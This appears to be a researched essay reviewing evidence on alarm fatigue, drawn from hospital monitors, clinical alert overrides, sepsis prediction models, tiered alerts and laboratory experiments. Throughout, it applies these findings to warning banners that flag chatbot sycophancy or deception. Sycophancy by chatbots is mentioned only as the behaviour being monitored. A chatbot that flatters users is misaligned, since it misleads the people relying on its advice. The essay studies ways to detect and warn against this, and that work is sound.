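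The study was too small to adjust for workload or for how ill the children were. Researchers at the same hospital filmed 38 nurses caring for 100 children over 551 hours for a larger study published in 2017. Healio's *Nurse response time to alarms varies based on intuition* (2017) reports that 50 of 11,745 alarms were actionable. After adjusting for other factors, the researchers found no link between response time and non-actionable alarms in the previous two hours, but several other factors affected response time.

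| Faster response | Slower response |
|---|---|
| Alarm for a lethal heart rhythm: 1.2 min | Other alarms: 10.4 min |
| Nurse with one patient: 3.5 min | Nurse with more than two patients: 10.6 min |
| Nurse with under a year's experience: 4.4 min | More experienced nurse: 8.8 min |
| Patient had an earlier alarm that needed action: 5.5 min | No such alarm: 10.7 min |
| No family in the room: 6.3 min | Family present: 11.7 min |

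This is fairly strong evidence against the idea that each unnecessary alarm slows a nurse for the next couple of hours. Fatigue could still build up over a longer period. HealthExec's *Nurse response times vary with pediatric monitor alarms* quotes the researchers' suggestion that long-term exposure may matter more than recent exposure. It also reports that responses became 15% slower with each hour of a shift. Experienced nurses responded more slowly, which fits an effect of long-term exposure, but they may also have learned which alarms they could safely leave.

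#### Workload and judgment

The difference between nurses with one patient and those with more than two suggests that workload matters. A nurse treating one child can't immediately check another, however seriously they take the alarm. Paine and colleagues describe a study of adult surgical patients that also fits this explanation. Nurses took 57.6 seconds to respond to patients in the quarter with the most alarms and 45.4 seconds in the quarter with the fewest. But the study found no link between response time and the number of false alarms, so the total number of alarms may have mattered more than how many were false.

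Much of the delay may also reflect sensible judgment by nurses. Children's Hospital of Philadelphia's *How Can We Improve Nurse Response Times to Bedside Alarms?* reports that nurses in the 2017 study responded to actionable alarms in under a minute on average, and concludes that they were highly skilled at predicting which alarms would be important. According to HealthDay's *Chronic Alarm Fatigue Key Determinant of Response Time* (2017), the slow responses put none of the 100 patients in danger. But Fierce Healthcare's *Alarm fatigue* reports that two critics called the response times "astonishing".

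Fifty actionable alarms are too few to rule out dangerous delays. Even if nurses dangerously delayed their response to 5% of such alarms, a sample of 50 would have about an 8% chance of including no dangerous delays. The definition of an actionable alarm may also leave out some slow responses. If a child's oxygen level drops and recovers before anyone arrives, no treatment follows, so reviewers may call the alarm non-actionable. A nurse who had arrived sooner might have given oxygen, which would have made the alarm actionable.

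Schondelmeyer and colleagues (2019), in *Nurse Responses to Physiologic Monitor Alarms on a General Pediatric Unit*, asked nine nurses to think aloud as they dealt with alarms. Only 7% of their 207 responses involved treatment. When nurses noticed an alarm from outside the room, they entered the room a third of the time. When they stayed out, they usually said that the alarm had been brief, that a relative or colleague was with the child, or that they had checked the child recently.

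These explanations are reasonable, but they cover only the alarms that nurses mentioned. The sessions with complete monitor data had 483 alarms and 175 recorded responses. Nurses may have silently dismissed the rest, stopped noticing them, or been unable to hear them. Two nurses said they couldn't hear one patient's monitor from another patient's room. Judgment explains many of the missing responses, but there is no way to tell how many came from fatigue.

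### Did fewer alarms help patients?

Hospitals have tried to reduce alarms by widening the limits that trigger them, delaying them by a few seconds, and adjusting settings for each patient. These methods usually work if the only goal is fewer alarms. Paine and colleagues found eight studies of attempts to reduce alarms, five of which also measured patient safety. The results varied considerably, as four of the eight studies show.

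| Setting and design | Change | Alarms | Patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recovery room, randomised trial | Lower limit for blood oxygen reduced from 90% to 85% | 61% fewer | Low oxygen for over a minute in 6%, compared with 2% |
| Adult ward, before and after | Oxygen monitoring for every patient, with wide limits and delays | 4 per patient per day afterwards, with no earlier count | Emergency rescues fell from 3.4 to 1.2 per 1,000 discharges |
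| Cardiac unit, before and after | Wider limits and changes to alarm priorities | 89% fewer audible alarms | No increase in adverse events |
| Children's ward, before and after | Wider limits, delays, daily electrode changes and earlier removal of monitors | Fell from 180 to 40 per patient per day | No missed sudden deterioration |

The recovery-room trial is the best test of a wider alarm limit because it changed only one setting and assigned patients at random. Alarms fell sharply, but three times as many patients had prolonged low oxygen. Nurses presumably responded to some of the alarms at 90% by helping patients before their oxygen fell further, so an alarm that seemed unnecessary could have helped prevent a more serious drop.

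The improvement on the adult ward was large, and transfers to intensive care also fell by about half. But the hospital introduced oxygen monitoring for every patient at the same time, so the result doesn't show that reducing alarms caused the improvement. It does suggest that a monitoring system with few alarms can help patients. The other two before-and-after studies are encouraging, though a single unit could easily go through a study period without a rare emergency even if the new settings were less safe.

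Delaying alarms involves a similar trade-off. The recovery-room researchers calculated that a 15-second delay would have prevented about as many alarms as the lower limit, but would have delayed the detection of sudden, severe drops in oxygen. *Clinical Alarms in a Gynaecological Surgical Unit* estimated that a ten-second delay could remove up to 42% of low-oxygen alarms, and that lowering the limit from 90% to 88% could remove up to 30%. The study's data couldn't show which of the patients concerned would have got worse.

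Tailoring alarm settings avoids some of this risk if it removes only alarms that need no response. Shanmugham, Strawderman and colleagues (2018), in *Alarm-Related Workload in Default and Modified Alarm Settings*, tested this with 30 nurses and nursing assistants in a simulator. One group had 18 alarms under default settings, and the other had 11 after the researchers removed seven that needed no response. Participants dealt with 68.9% of alarms under the default settings and 86.7% under the modified ones.

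That increase doesn't necessarily mean that participants responded better to important alarms. Eight alarms in each group were actionable, and participants dealt with an average of 12.4 alarms under the default settings and 9.5 under the tailored ones. Both groups could therefore have dealt with all eight and differed only in how many unnecessary alarms they answered. The tailored group did report a lower workload, which would be worthwhile even if they responded no better to serious alarms.

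Improving the signal can also reduce false alarms. In one randomised trial in Paine's review, disposable electrode wires led to 29% fewer alarms for lost or faulty connections than reusable wires, with no adverse outcomes. Drew and colleagues recommend that monitors use all the available heart traces, which could have prevented many of the false alarms from the patient with a weak signal. Similarly, a better probe for a chatbot could reduce false alerts without raising the threshold.

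Hospitals have also tried to change how nurses respond to alarms. *Improving nurses' alarm-management performance with a behavioral reminder*, published in September 2026, reports that response times fell by about 15% to 23% among nurses who used a reminder. *Effectiveness of application of a manual for improvement of alarms management* reports that after nurses received a manual, the share of alarms they dealt with effectively rose from 38.9% to 46.9%. These figures don't show whether patients did better.

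Klopfenstein and colleagues say it also remains unknown whether fewer alarms reduce fatigue, partly because researchers had no validated way to measure alarm fatigue until recently. Raising the threshold for trait alerts would almost certainly reduce their number, but an operator would need another measure to know whether users were better off. The operator could randomly assign users to different thresholds and compare how often they followed bad advice.

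### From nurses to chatbot users

The alarm counts are more relevant to chatbots than the response times. Any monitor can correctly flag events that need no response, or produce most of its alerts for a few people. But how nurses respond depends on their job, and chatbot users are in a very different position.

Users would probably see far fewer alerts than hospital staff hear. In the earlier example, the average user had one false alert about every two weeks. At that rate, it would take more than a year to see 29, the two-hour maximum for a patient in Bonafide's lowest group. Even the heaviest user in the example would see at most about ten false alerts a day, compared with 187 audible alarms per bed per day in San Francisco. The hospital studies therefore can't show how quickly people would start to ignore an occasional banner.

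Nurses also have professional reasons to respond to alarms, because they are trained, on duty and responsible for their patients' safety. Chatbot users can dismiss a warning without explaining themselves to anyone, although they also have to live with the results of bad advice. They are already looking at the screen when the warning appears, whereas a nurse may have to leave one patient to check on another.

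Perhaps the most important difference is that nurses can check the patient. *The heuristics of nurse responsiveness to critical patient monitor and ventilator alarms* (Joshi, van de Mortel and colleagues, 2017) reports that nurses in one neonatal unit were already in the room for 35% of critical alarms. Each time nurses look at a patient, they can learn whether the alarm was worth answering. This may be how the nurses in Philadelphia learned to recognise the alarms that mattered.

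A chatbot user who ignores a sycophancy warning may never find out whether it was right. Without that feedback, users would have little chance to learn which warnings to take seriously, and might judge them all by one or two memorable mistakes. An operator could help users learn by showing a second model's opinion with the warning, as long as that model isn't sycophantic too.

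## Records of computer alerts to clinicians

When a doctor orders a drug on a hospital computer, the software compares the order with the patient's record and may open a window warning of an allergy, a dangerous drug combination or too high a dose. Other programs estimate a patient's risk of an illness and warn staff when it passes a threshold. These alerts resemble trait alerts more closely than bedside alarms do, because software scores a case and interrupts someone who is already reading a screen. The software logs what the clinician does next, so researchers have records of millions of responses.

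### Overridden alerts

Clinicians can usually override an alert, meaning they dismiss it and carry on. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) cites a 2006 review by van der Sijs and colleagues that found override rates of 49% to 96%. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) found almost the same range, 46% to 96%, in 23 studies. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* reports that clinicians in two Saudi hospitals overrode 95% of 4.4 million alerts. Inpatient orders there set off more than three alerts each.

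Clinicians seem to spend very little time on most alerts. *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support* (2026) cites a large health system where pop-ups appeared 53,106 times a month and took up about 71 hours of staff time. That averages just under five seconds per alert, which is enough time to recognise a familiar warning but not to look anything up.

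A high override rate could mean that clinicians have stopped reading alerts, or that they read them and correctly reject them. To tell the difference, reviewers check patients' records to judge whether each override was reasonable. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* (Slight et al., 2013) reports such a review for warnings about drug interactions in primary care. Doctors overrode 60% of the warnings, and reviewers judged 68% of a sample of 496 overrides appropriate. For drugs that can harm the kidneys, *Understanding physicians' behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients* reports that doctors overrode 78% of alerts, but reviewers judged only 29% of 289 sampled overrides appropriate.

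If those samples were typical, doctors wrongly dismissed about 19% of the interaction alerts and 55% of the kidney alerts. The override rates, 60% and 78%, differ much less. The samples probably weren't quite typical, since Slight and colleagues took theirs from the 62 clinicians with the highest override rates.

The standard for an appropriate override also varies. In Poly's review, reviewers judged between 0% and 95% of drug interaction alert overrides appropriate, depending on the study. Many accepted a prescriber's stated plan to monitor the patient, one of the most common reasons given, though a plan doesn't prove that the monitoring took place. Five of the 23 studies examined harm from drugs, and all five linked inappropriate overrides to more harm.

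Doctors are sometimes right to ignore alerts. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses* (2022) examined 382 alerts for 20 drugs whose alerts doctors often overrode, and found that only 28 (7%) were clinically relevant.

An operator of trait alerts would face the same puzzle if users closed 90% of the banners. Reviewers could read a sample of the dismissed cases, but they would have less information than hospital reviewers do, because a chat log rarely shows why the user closed the banner or what they did with the advice.

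### Repetition and workload

Alarm fatigue, which researchers in this field call alert fatigue, could have at least two causes. People might have too much to deal with and too little time to pick out the useful alerts, or they might gradually stop noticing an alert they have seen many times. Ancker and colleagues tested both explanations with three and a half years of records from 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York. The clinicians received about 1.27 million reminders about care such as vaccinations and cancer screening, and 326,000 drug alerts.

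The typical clinician accepted 19% of reminders and almost no drug alerts. Acceptance of reminders fell by 30% for each additional reminder per visit, and by 10% for each rise of five percentage points in the share of reminders that the clinician had already seen for the same patient that year. The number of patients or visits a clinician handled made no measurable difference.

If the first of these relationships is causal, adding reminders can reduce the number that clinicians act on. A clinician who receives three reminders per visit and accepts 20% of them acts on an average of 0.6. With a fourth reminder, acceptance falls to 14%, and the average falls to 0.56. The clinicians in the study received about 3.2 reminders per visit, so they were already near the point where another reminder would not increase the number they acted on. An interface with separate alerts for six traits could have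 the same problem.

But accepting fewer reminders may also be partly why some clinicians see more of them. A flu vaccine reminder presumably stops once the patient has had the vaccine, so a clinician who accepts few reminders will see more repeats and therefore more reminders per visit. Ancker and colleagues compared clinicians rather than changing the number of reminders, so they couldn't separate the two effects. The 2006 review found no relationship across studies between the number of alerts and the share overridden. However, at one hospital, pharmacists' override rate fell from 93% to 86% after irrelevant drug alerts were switched off.

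Ancker and colleagues found little sign that clinicians accepted reminders less often over time. Of six new reminders, only one showed an early peak in acceptance followed by a fall. That reminder was for flu vaccination, and later in the season more patients would already have had the vaccine elsewhere. Six reminders is a small sample, though, and in another study they cite, doctors' response rate to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks.

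These clinicians typically received more than 4,000 reminders a year, far more than the number of trait alerts an average chatbot user would see, so trait alerts alone seem unlikely to overload users. Repetition is a more plausible problem, because a few users would probably get most of the false alerts. After overriding a reminder once, clinicians overrode 88% of its repeats.

Expertise may also affect how often people accept alerts. Nurse practitioners were more than four times as likely as doctors to accept drug alerts, though both groups accepted under 1% of them. One explanation Ancker and colleagues offer is that nurse practitioners have less training in pharmacology. Chatbot users often ask about subjects they don't know well, so they might defer to alerts, including false ones, more readily than doctors do.

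### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection in which the body damages its own organs. In 2018 Epic Systems, a maker of medical record software, released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes, and hundreds of American hospitals adopted it. Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. The model's AUROC was 0.63, which they called "substantially worse" than its developer had reported.

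Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the stays, a base rate of 6.6%. The model raised alerts in 6,971 stays, or 18%. It caught 843 of the sepsis cases and missed 1,709, for a sensitivity of 33% and a PPV of 12%. Its false-positive rate was 17%, so an alert was only about twice as likely for a patient with sepsis as for one without.

Even fewer alerts could have changed a patient's treatment. Only 183, or one in 38, caught sepsis in a patient who had not received antibiotics promptly.

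Epic disputed the study, Jercich reports in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the study's researchers said Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but identified sepsis from billing codes, which the researchers considered too imprecise. The same model can appear accurate or inaccurate depending on how cases are defined.

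Another problem was that the first version used antibiotic orders to predict sepsis, so it could score well by flagging patients whose doctors already suspected an infection. Such alerts give the doctor no new information. A sycophancy monitor would have the same flaw if it responded to users' complaints about flattery. Performance also varied widely between hospitals. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) cites AUCs from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83.

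In 2022, Epic released a second version, which hospitals can adjust using their own patients' records. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems. For each system, they chose the threshold that gave a sensitivity of 60%.

| Health system | Base rate | AUROC | Threshold score | False-positive rate | PPV |
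|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 4.1% | 0.82 | 14 | 17% | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 6.4% | 0.85 | 29 | 12% | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 3.5% | 0.90 | 37 | 6% | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 1.8% | 0.92 | 35 | 4% | 20% |

This time, the outside results were similar to or better than the AUROCs of 0.83 to 0.86 that Epic had reported. The new version also clearly improved on the old one, which had a PPV of 7% to 14% at the same sensitivity. But about three quarters or more of the patients the new version flagged still didn't have sepsis.

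MetroHealth had the best AUROC and a third of Oregon's false-positive rate, but its PPV was lower than Oregon's because sepsis was less than a third as common at MetroHealth. A threshold of 14 caught 60% of cases in Michigan, while a threshold of 37 caught the same share at Emory. A chatbot operator who copied a threshold from one model or group of users to another could easily set it too high or too low.

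The 60% sensitivity also leaves out some patients. Scores from the first hour are unreliable without a blood count, so the researchers excluded patients who developed sepsis in that hour before a count was available. They made up 30% of all sepsis cases in Michigan. Counting them as missed lowers the sensitivity there to about 42%.

The PPVs in the table count each hospital visit once. When the researchers instead counted every score above the threshold and checked whether sepsis followed within 12 hours, PPV fell to 3–5%, which means 21 to 35 alerts for each correct one. Silencing further alerts for eight hours after the first greatly reduced their number, but PPV stayed low.

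The alerts may even have seemed more accurate than they were, because the study's definition of sepsis required that doctors had ordered antibiotics and a test for infection, and an alert could prompt them to order both. An operator who checked trait alerts against user feedback would have the same problem, since someone who has just read a sycophancy warning is more likely to call the answer sycophantic.

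### Whether sepsis alerts help patients

An alert with a low PPV can still save lives if staff can check patients quickly. Some of the best-known evidence comes from the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), which monitored 590,736 patients in five hospitals. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* (2026) describes a study of 6,877 patients with sepsis whom the system had flagged before they received antibiotics. After adjustment for how ill they were, patients were less likely to die in hospital if a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours.

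This comparison can't show that the alert saved lives, because the system had flagged every patient in it. It compares prompt responses with late or absent ones, and clinicians may respond faster to patients who would have done better anyway. Suppose the speed of response has no effect on survival, and that 10 of 100 patients with typical sepsis die, along with 20 of 100 patients with confusing symptoms. If clinicians respond promptly to 80 of the typical patients and 40 of the confusing ones, 13% of the prompt group die, compared with 18% of the rest, so prompt response wrongly appears to protect patients.

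The researchers could adjust for what the medical record contained, but not for everything a doctor notices at the bedside or for how well staffed the ward was. The analysis also left out patients without sepsis, so it did not measure the burden of false alerts. An operator comparing users who followed sycophancy warnings with those who dismissed them would also face unmeasured differences between the groups, because people who follow warnings are probably more careful in other ways.

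Randomised trials avoid this by deciding at random who gets the alert. The same review describes one with 598 sepsis patients in an emergency department, where a warning in the record and a message to a pharmacist cut the median wait for antibiotics from 3.0 hours to 2.3. Patients whose clinicians got the alert also spent more days alive and out of hospital over the next four weeks, 24.1 compared with 22.5. In a Thai hospital, an alert based on machine learning raised the share of patients who received antibiotics within an hour from 60% to 68%. These trials are better evidence that alerts speed up treatment, although the message to the pharmacist may explain some of the effect in the first one.

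Evidence on deaths is encouraging but less secure. *Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments* (2024) pooled 18 studies and found a 19% lower risk of death with alerts. *Digital innovation in healthcare* (2025) studied 718,000 patients in Britain's National Health Service and shows how simple before-and-after comparisons can mislead. Deaths fell in every hospital group that introduced a screening tool, but they had already been changing. After the researchers adjusted for that trend, the fall was statistically significant in only two of the three groups.

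### Pop-ups, passive displays and tiers

Designers can warn people without interrupting them. *Risk Model–Guided Clinical Decision Support for Suicide Screening* (Walsh, Ripperger and colleagues, 2025) compared two ways of telling neurologists that a model had rated a patient at higher risk of attempting suicide. The model flagged 8% of visits. In a random half of these, a pop-up suggested assessing the patient, and in the rest the same message appeared only if the clinician pointed at an icon.

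Clinicians chose to assess the patient in 42% of visits with the pop-up and 4% of those with the icon. There was written evidence of an assessment in 22% and 4% of visits, respectively. In the same clinics a year earlier, the figure for similar patients was 8%, so the icon did no better than having no alert, and possibly worse. A small sycophancy gauge in the corner of a chat window could go unnoticed in the same way.

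The clinicians often responded even though very few of the flagged patients seem to have been in immediate danger. The model estimated their average risk of attempting suicide within 30 days at about 3.4%, which would mean about 19 attempts among the 561 patients. The researchers found none on record. Some attempts may have gone unrecorded, but the model probably overestimated the risk in these clinics.

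A tiered system reserves pop-ups for the most serious cases to keep them effective. This can also make the pop-ups more accurate. Hauskrecht, Batal and colleagues (2012), in *Outlier detection for patient monitoring and alerting*, built software that flagged unusual treatment decisions after heart surgery. Experts judged between 25% and 66% of the alerts to be correct, and the share was highest for the most unusual decisions.

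The largest recent test of tiered alerts took place at Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool there that sends a clinician's notes to a language model at several points in a visit. The model returns green for no concern, yellow for moderate concern or red for serious concern. Only red opens a pop-up. Yellow appears as a bell that the clinician can ignore, and green appears as a check mark. Penda added the check mark because clinicians were pausing in case a warning was coming.

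Penda had to adjust the threshold repeatedly. Early versions showed red whenever parts of a patient's history were missing, which was reasonable in principle but required more complete histories than the clinics could manage. Warnings could also come too late. If one arrived when the patient left for the pharmacy, the clinician had often already explained the treatment and found it awkward to take back.

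The study covered 39,849 visits. Penda randomly chose about half of its clinicians to see the alerts and ran the tool silently for the others, so the researchers knew which alerts the second group would have seen. Independent doctors then rated a sample of the visits. The table groups these visits by the last colour the tool gave and shows how often the doctors found an error in each group.

| Last colour | Errors in diagnosis | Errors in treatment | Errors in choice of tests |
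|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 46% | 68% | 29% |
| Yellow | 35% | 54% | 33% |
| Green | 21% | 34% | 31% |

The colours were informative about diagnosis and treatment but not about the choice of tests. The doctors found errors in a third of the treatments marked green, though some of these may be differences of opinion, since the doctors often disagreed about what counted as an error. Even so, a clinician who took the check mark as proof that a treatment was sound would be showing automation bias.

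At first, clinicians largely ignored the red alerts. Between 35% and 40% of visits ended with a red alert unresolved, whether or not the clinician could see the alerts. Penda then made the tool faster, had colleagues coach each other, and told clinicians how their rates compared with everyone else's. The share of visits with unresolved red alerts fell to 20% among clinicians who saw the alerts and stayed at 40% among those who didn't. Because Penda made these changes at around the same time, we can't tell from the study which ones worked. A chatbot company could also make its alerts faster, but coaching millions of users would probably be impractical.

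In the period after these changes, clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer errors in diagnosis and 13% fewer in treatment. They also learned from it, as the share of their visits that set off a red alert in the first place fell from 45% to 35%. OpenAI, whose model the tool used, paid for the study and took part in the analysis, but the doctors who rated the visits didn't know which clinicians had seen alerts.

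Fewer errors did not clearly lead to healthier patients. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised trial of the tool with 9,691 patients and 103 clinicians. Notes and decisions improved, according to the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*. But ReachMD reports that treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients whose clinicians had the tool and 2.0% of the others. The difference was not statistically significant. With so few failures, the results are compatible with anything from about 0.4 percentage points fewer failures to 0.8 more. epocrates, a medical reference service, reports that detecting a modest benefit would take more than 100,000 patients. Most bad advice from a chatbot probably does no measurable harm either,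 so a trial of trait alerts might need to be as large to show that they protect users.

Pop-ups have a mixed record across other trials. *Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence Systems in Healthcare* (2026) reviewed 54 randomised trials, including 14 of systems that predict risks or support decisions. Ten of the 14 had positive results, and the other four often used alerts that interrupted clinicians and required a response. Four trials are too few to establish that the interruptions were the cause, and Walsh's results show that a pop-up can be much better than an icon at getting people to act.

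A chatbot could copy Penda's tiers by showing a small mark for moderate scores and a banner for high ones. But Penda's red alerts reflected both how likely an error was and how much harm it could do, while a persona vector's score measures only how strongly a trait appears. Lavish praise for a birthday poem could score higher for sycophancy than mild encouragement to invest a pension in a friend's restaurant. To interrupt users only in the gravest cases, the operator would need a second system to judge the potential harm in each conversation.

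## Experiments on how people respond to unreliable alarms

Hospital records show what staff did about an alert, but seldom whether earlier false alarms were the reason. In a laboratory, researchers can choose how often an alarm is wrong, assign people to different alarms at random, and know the right answer every time. But participants in many of these experiments could find out whether an alarm had been right, which chatbot users often can't.

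### Compliance and reliance

Researchers distinguish compliance, acting on an alarm when it sounds, from reliance, assuming that all is well when it is silent. The distinction goes back to *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings* (Meyer, 2001). Participants in its experiment partly adjusted to how valid the warnings were, but kept responding to invalid ones throughout. Invalid warnings were especially hard to ignore when they were built into the information people were judging. Highlighting suspect sentences in a chatbot's answer might therefore influence users more than a banner above it, even when the highlights are wrong.

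In theory, false alarms reduce compliance because they lower PPV, while misses reduce reliance because they lower negative predictive value (NPV), the share of silences that are correct.

Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, tested this with 32 students, who used a joystick to follow a moving target while they watched a gauge. Checking the gauge took some mental arithmetic. For example, if the safe value was 5,500 and the permitted range was 800 either way, students had to report a failure when the reading went below 4,700 or above 6,300. Failures occurred in half of the 30-second trials.

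One group had no alarm and another had a perfect one. A third group's alarm caught all 40 failures but also sounded in 32 of the 40 normal trials. The fourth group's alarm never gave a false alarm but missed 32 of the 40 failures. Both imperfect alarms were right in 60% of trials, and students knew which kind of error to expect.

Misses reduced only reliance. Students with the miss-prone alarm responded to true alarms in 0.37 seconds, about as quickly as those with the perfect alarm (0.41 seconds). They also watched the gauge closely enough to catch 95% of the failures the alarm missed.

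False alarms reduced both compliance and reliance. Students whose system gave false alarms took 1.69 seconds to respond to a true alarm, while students with no alarm took 0.91 seconds to report a failure in the equivalent trials. The false-alarm group also followed the target less accurately than the perfect-alarm group when the alarm was silent. Their alarm never missed a failure, so they had no need to check the gauge during silence, but they seem to have checked it anyway.

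The study was small, with about eight students in each group. The false-alarm group heard 72 alarms and the miss group only eight, so interruptions may have caused some of the harm. Dixon and colleagues suggest another explanation, that false alarms are more noticeable than misses and may lower people's opinion of the whole system.

Other experiments have given conflicting results on whether compliance and reliance are independent. *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms* (Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek, 2014) found no clear sign that false alarms reduced reliance. But it cites several studies that did find a link between compliance and reliance, including *Measures of reliance and compliance in aided visual scanning* (Meyer, Wiczorek and Günzler).

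False alarms aren't always worse than misses, either. Schuler (2024), in *Navigating Imperfect Automation*, describes work by Wickens and Colcombe in which student pilots watched for conflicts between aircraft. The pilots did better with an alarm that produced four false alarms for every miss than with one that produced equal numbers of each. An operator therefore can't assume that reducing false alerts by raising the threshold for trait alerts will help users.

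An unreliable alarm may also damage trust in a better one. In *Using Multiple Imperfect Diagnostic Automation*, Keller and Rice had 36 people monitor two gauges with separate alarms that differed in reliability. The results suggest that people judged the system as a whole instead of each alarm separately. If chatbot users do the same, a poor deception alert could make them ignore a good alert for invented facts.

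### Responding to some alarms and ignoring others

Some of the earliest laboratory work on false alarms used the threat of an electric shock. The psychologist Breznitz studied how false alarms affected people's fear and their efforts to protect themselves. Participants received three successive warnings over three minutes and could take protective action at any time during them. Most of those who acted did so as soon as the first warning began. A sycophancy warning is unlikely to cause much fear, so later experiments with routine alarms are probably a better guide to how users would respond.

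*System Operator Response to Warnings of Danger* (Getty, Swets and colleagues, 1995) measured how PPV affected response time. According to Manzey and colleagues, most responses were quick when at least 39% of alarms were real, but slow when only 25% were. The example sycophancy monitor's PPV was above both levels in personal guidance conversations (47%) and below both across all traffic (4%).

In *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) gave 138 students a demanding task and interrupted them with alarms, of which 25%, 50% or 75% were real. About 90% of the students roughly matched their response rate to the share of real alarms, a pattern known as probability matching. The rest responded to all of the alarms or none of them.

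Matching the response rate to the share of alarms that are real is a poor strategy when people can't tell real alarms from false ones and both errors are equally bad. If 30% of alarms are real, someone who ignores them all is right 70% of the time. Someone who responds to a random 30% is right only 58% of the time, because they respond to 30% of the real alarms and ignore 70% of the false ones (0.3 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.7).

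Manzey and colleagues extended this work to a wider range of PPVs in four experiments with 256 people. Participants ran a simulated chemical plant, where they ordered supplies and decided whether to rework containers of the product. A red light indicated a faulty container and a green light a good one. The detector caught 80% of faulty containers and wrongly flagged 40% of good ones. The researchers varied the PPV from 10% to 90% by changing only how common faults were.

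In the first experiment, 56 people had no way to check the light. When 10% of alarms were real, participants eventually responded to about 16% of them. That average is close to the share of alarms that were real, but individuals differed widely. Across the three conditions with PPVs of 50% or less, 16 of the 35 participants ignored at least 90% of alarms, three responded to nearly all of them, and the other 16 responded to some and ignored others.

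The table shows how often people with this mixed strategy responded to alarms, and how often they would be right if they responded to the same share of alarms, chosen at random.

| Alarms that were real | Alarms they responded to | Expected correct decisions | Best possible without checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20% | 74% | 90% |
| 30% | 47% | 51% | 70% |
| 50% | 66% | 50% | 50% |
| 70% | 84% | 64% | 70% |

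These participants responded more often than matching would predict. The experiment penalised both errors equally, but people may still have felt that missing a real fault was worse. If it was worse, responding to more alarms would have been reasonable.

An average response rate for trait alerts could be equally misleading. If users followed half of the banners, everyone might have followed every second one, or half the users might have followed them all while the rest had stopped looking. Security analysts sometimes go further and write rules that suppress whole groups of alerts, according to Ndichu and colleagues. Chatbot users could similarly turn alerts off in the settings.

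Schuler combined results from 22 studies in which people dealt with an alarm while doing another task. For every ten-point rise in PPV, the share of alarms that people followed without checking rose by about seven points. In the earlier example, making the chatbot half as sycophantic lowered the alert's PPV from 47% to 30%. If the same pattern held for chatbot alerts, users would follow about 13 fewer alerts in every 100 without checking, though they might check some of those 13 instead.

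### When people can check

In the second experiment by Manzey and colleagues, participants could open an image that always showed whether the container was faulty. Doing so took about eight seconds, during which they couldn't work on their other task.

People almost stopped ignoring alarms. In the two conditions with the lowest PPVs, only two of 32 participants ignored more than half of the alarms by the end, and nobody ignored nearly all of them. Even when nine in ten alarms were false, people checked most of them and made the right decision on 98% of alarms. When nine in ten alarms were real, they made the right decision on only 87%, because they often followed the alarm without checking.

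Checking alarms took time away from the other task. When the PPV was 50% or less, people completed about 61 orders, compared with 75 in the first experiment. When the researchers made each check take about 14 seconds, people checked only slightly less often. Adding a third task had a larger effect. When 10% of alarms were real, people now ignored most of them, and three of the 12 participants ignored more than 90%.

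People may therefore ignore unreliable alarms mainly when they can't check them or are too busy to do so. A warning about an invented citation resembles the second experiment, because the user can look the citation up. A sycophancy warning is closer to the first, because flattery is much harder to check. An operator could probably tolerate a lower PPV for alerts about facts than about flattery.

### Is 70% reliability enough?

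In 2007, Wickens and Dixon looked for a minimum standard of reliability for alarms by pooling 35 results from 20 studies that compared people using imperfect diagnostic aids with people working alone. Schuler reports that the aids helped on average when they were right more than about 70% of the time, and that people did better without them when they were right less often.

This figure is an average, and reliability accounted for only 41% of the variation between results. Dixon and colleagues' experiment shows that equally reliable alarms can have different effects. Both of their imperfect alarms were right 60% of the time. Compared with students who had no alarm, those with the false-alarm-prone one detected failures more slowly and less accurately, while those with the miss-prone one did about as well.

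The break-even point also depends on how well people do without alerts. An alert that is often wrong could help someone who rarely notices flattery but distract someone who is good at spotting it.

The 70% figure would be especially misleading for trait alerts because reliability counts correct silences as well as correct alarms. A monitor with 90% sensitivity and a 10% false-positive rate is right 90% of the time at any base rate, well above 70%. But if sycophancy occurs in 0.5% of conversations, only about 4% of its alerts are right. At that base rate, a monitor that never fired would be right 99.5% of the time but would detect no sycophancy.

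### Habituation and learned distrust

People can stop responding to a warning for two reasons. One is habituation, where they respond less because they have seen the warning many times. This can happen even if every warning is correct. The other is learned distrust, which develops when people find that warnings are wrong. Redesigning the warning might restore attention after habituation, but it wouldn't make an inaccurate alert more believable.

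In *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain* (2015), Anderson, Vance and colleagues scanned people's brains while repeatedly showing them computer security warnings. Activity in visual processing areas fell sharply the second time people saw a warning and kept falling after that. It fell much less when the warning's appearance changed each time. Since activity dropped after a single viewing, people must have started paying less attention without a long history of false alarms.

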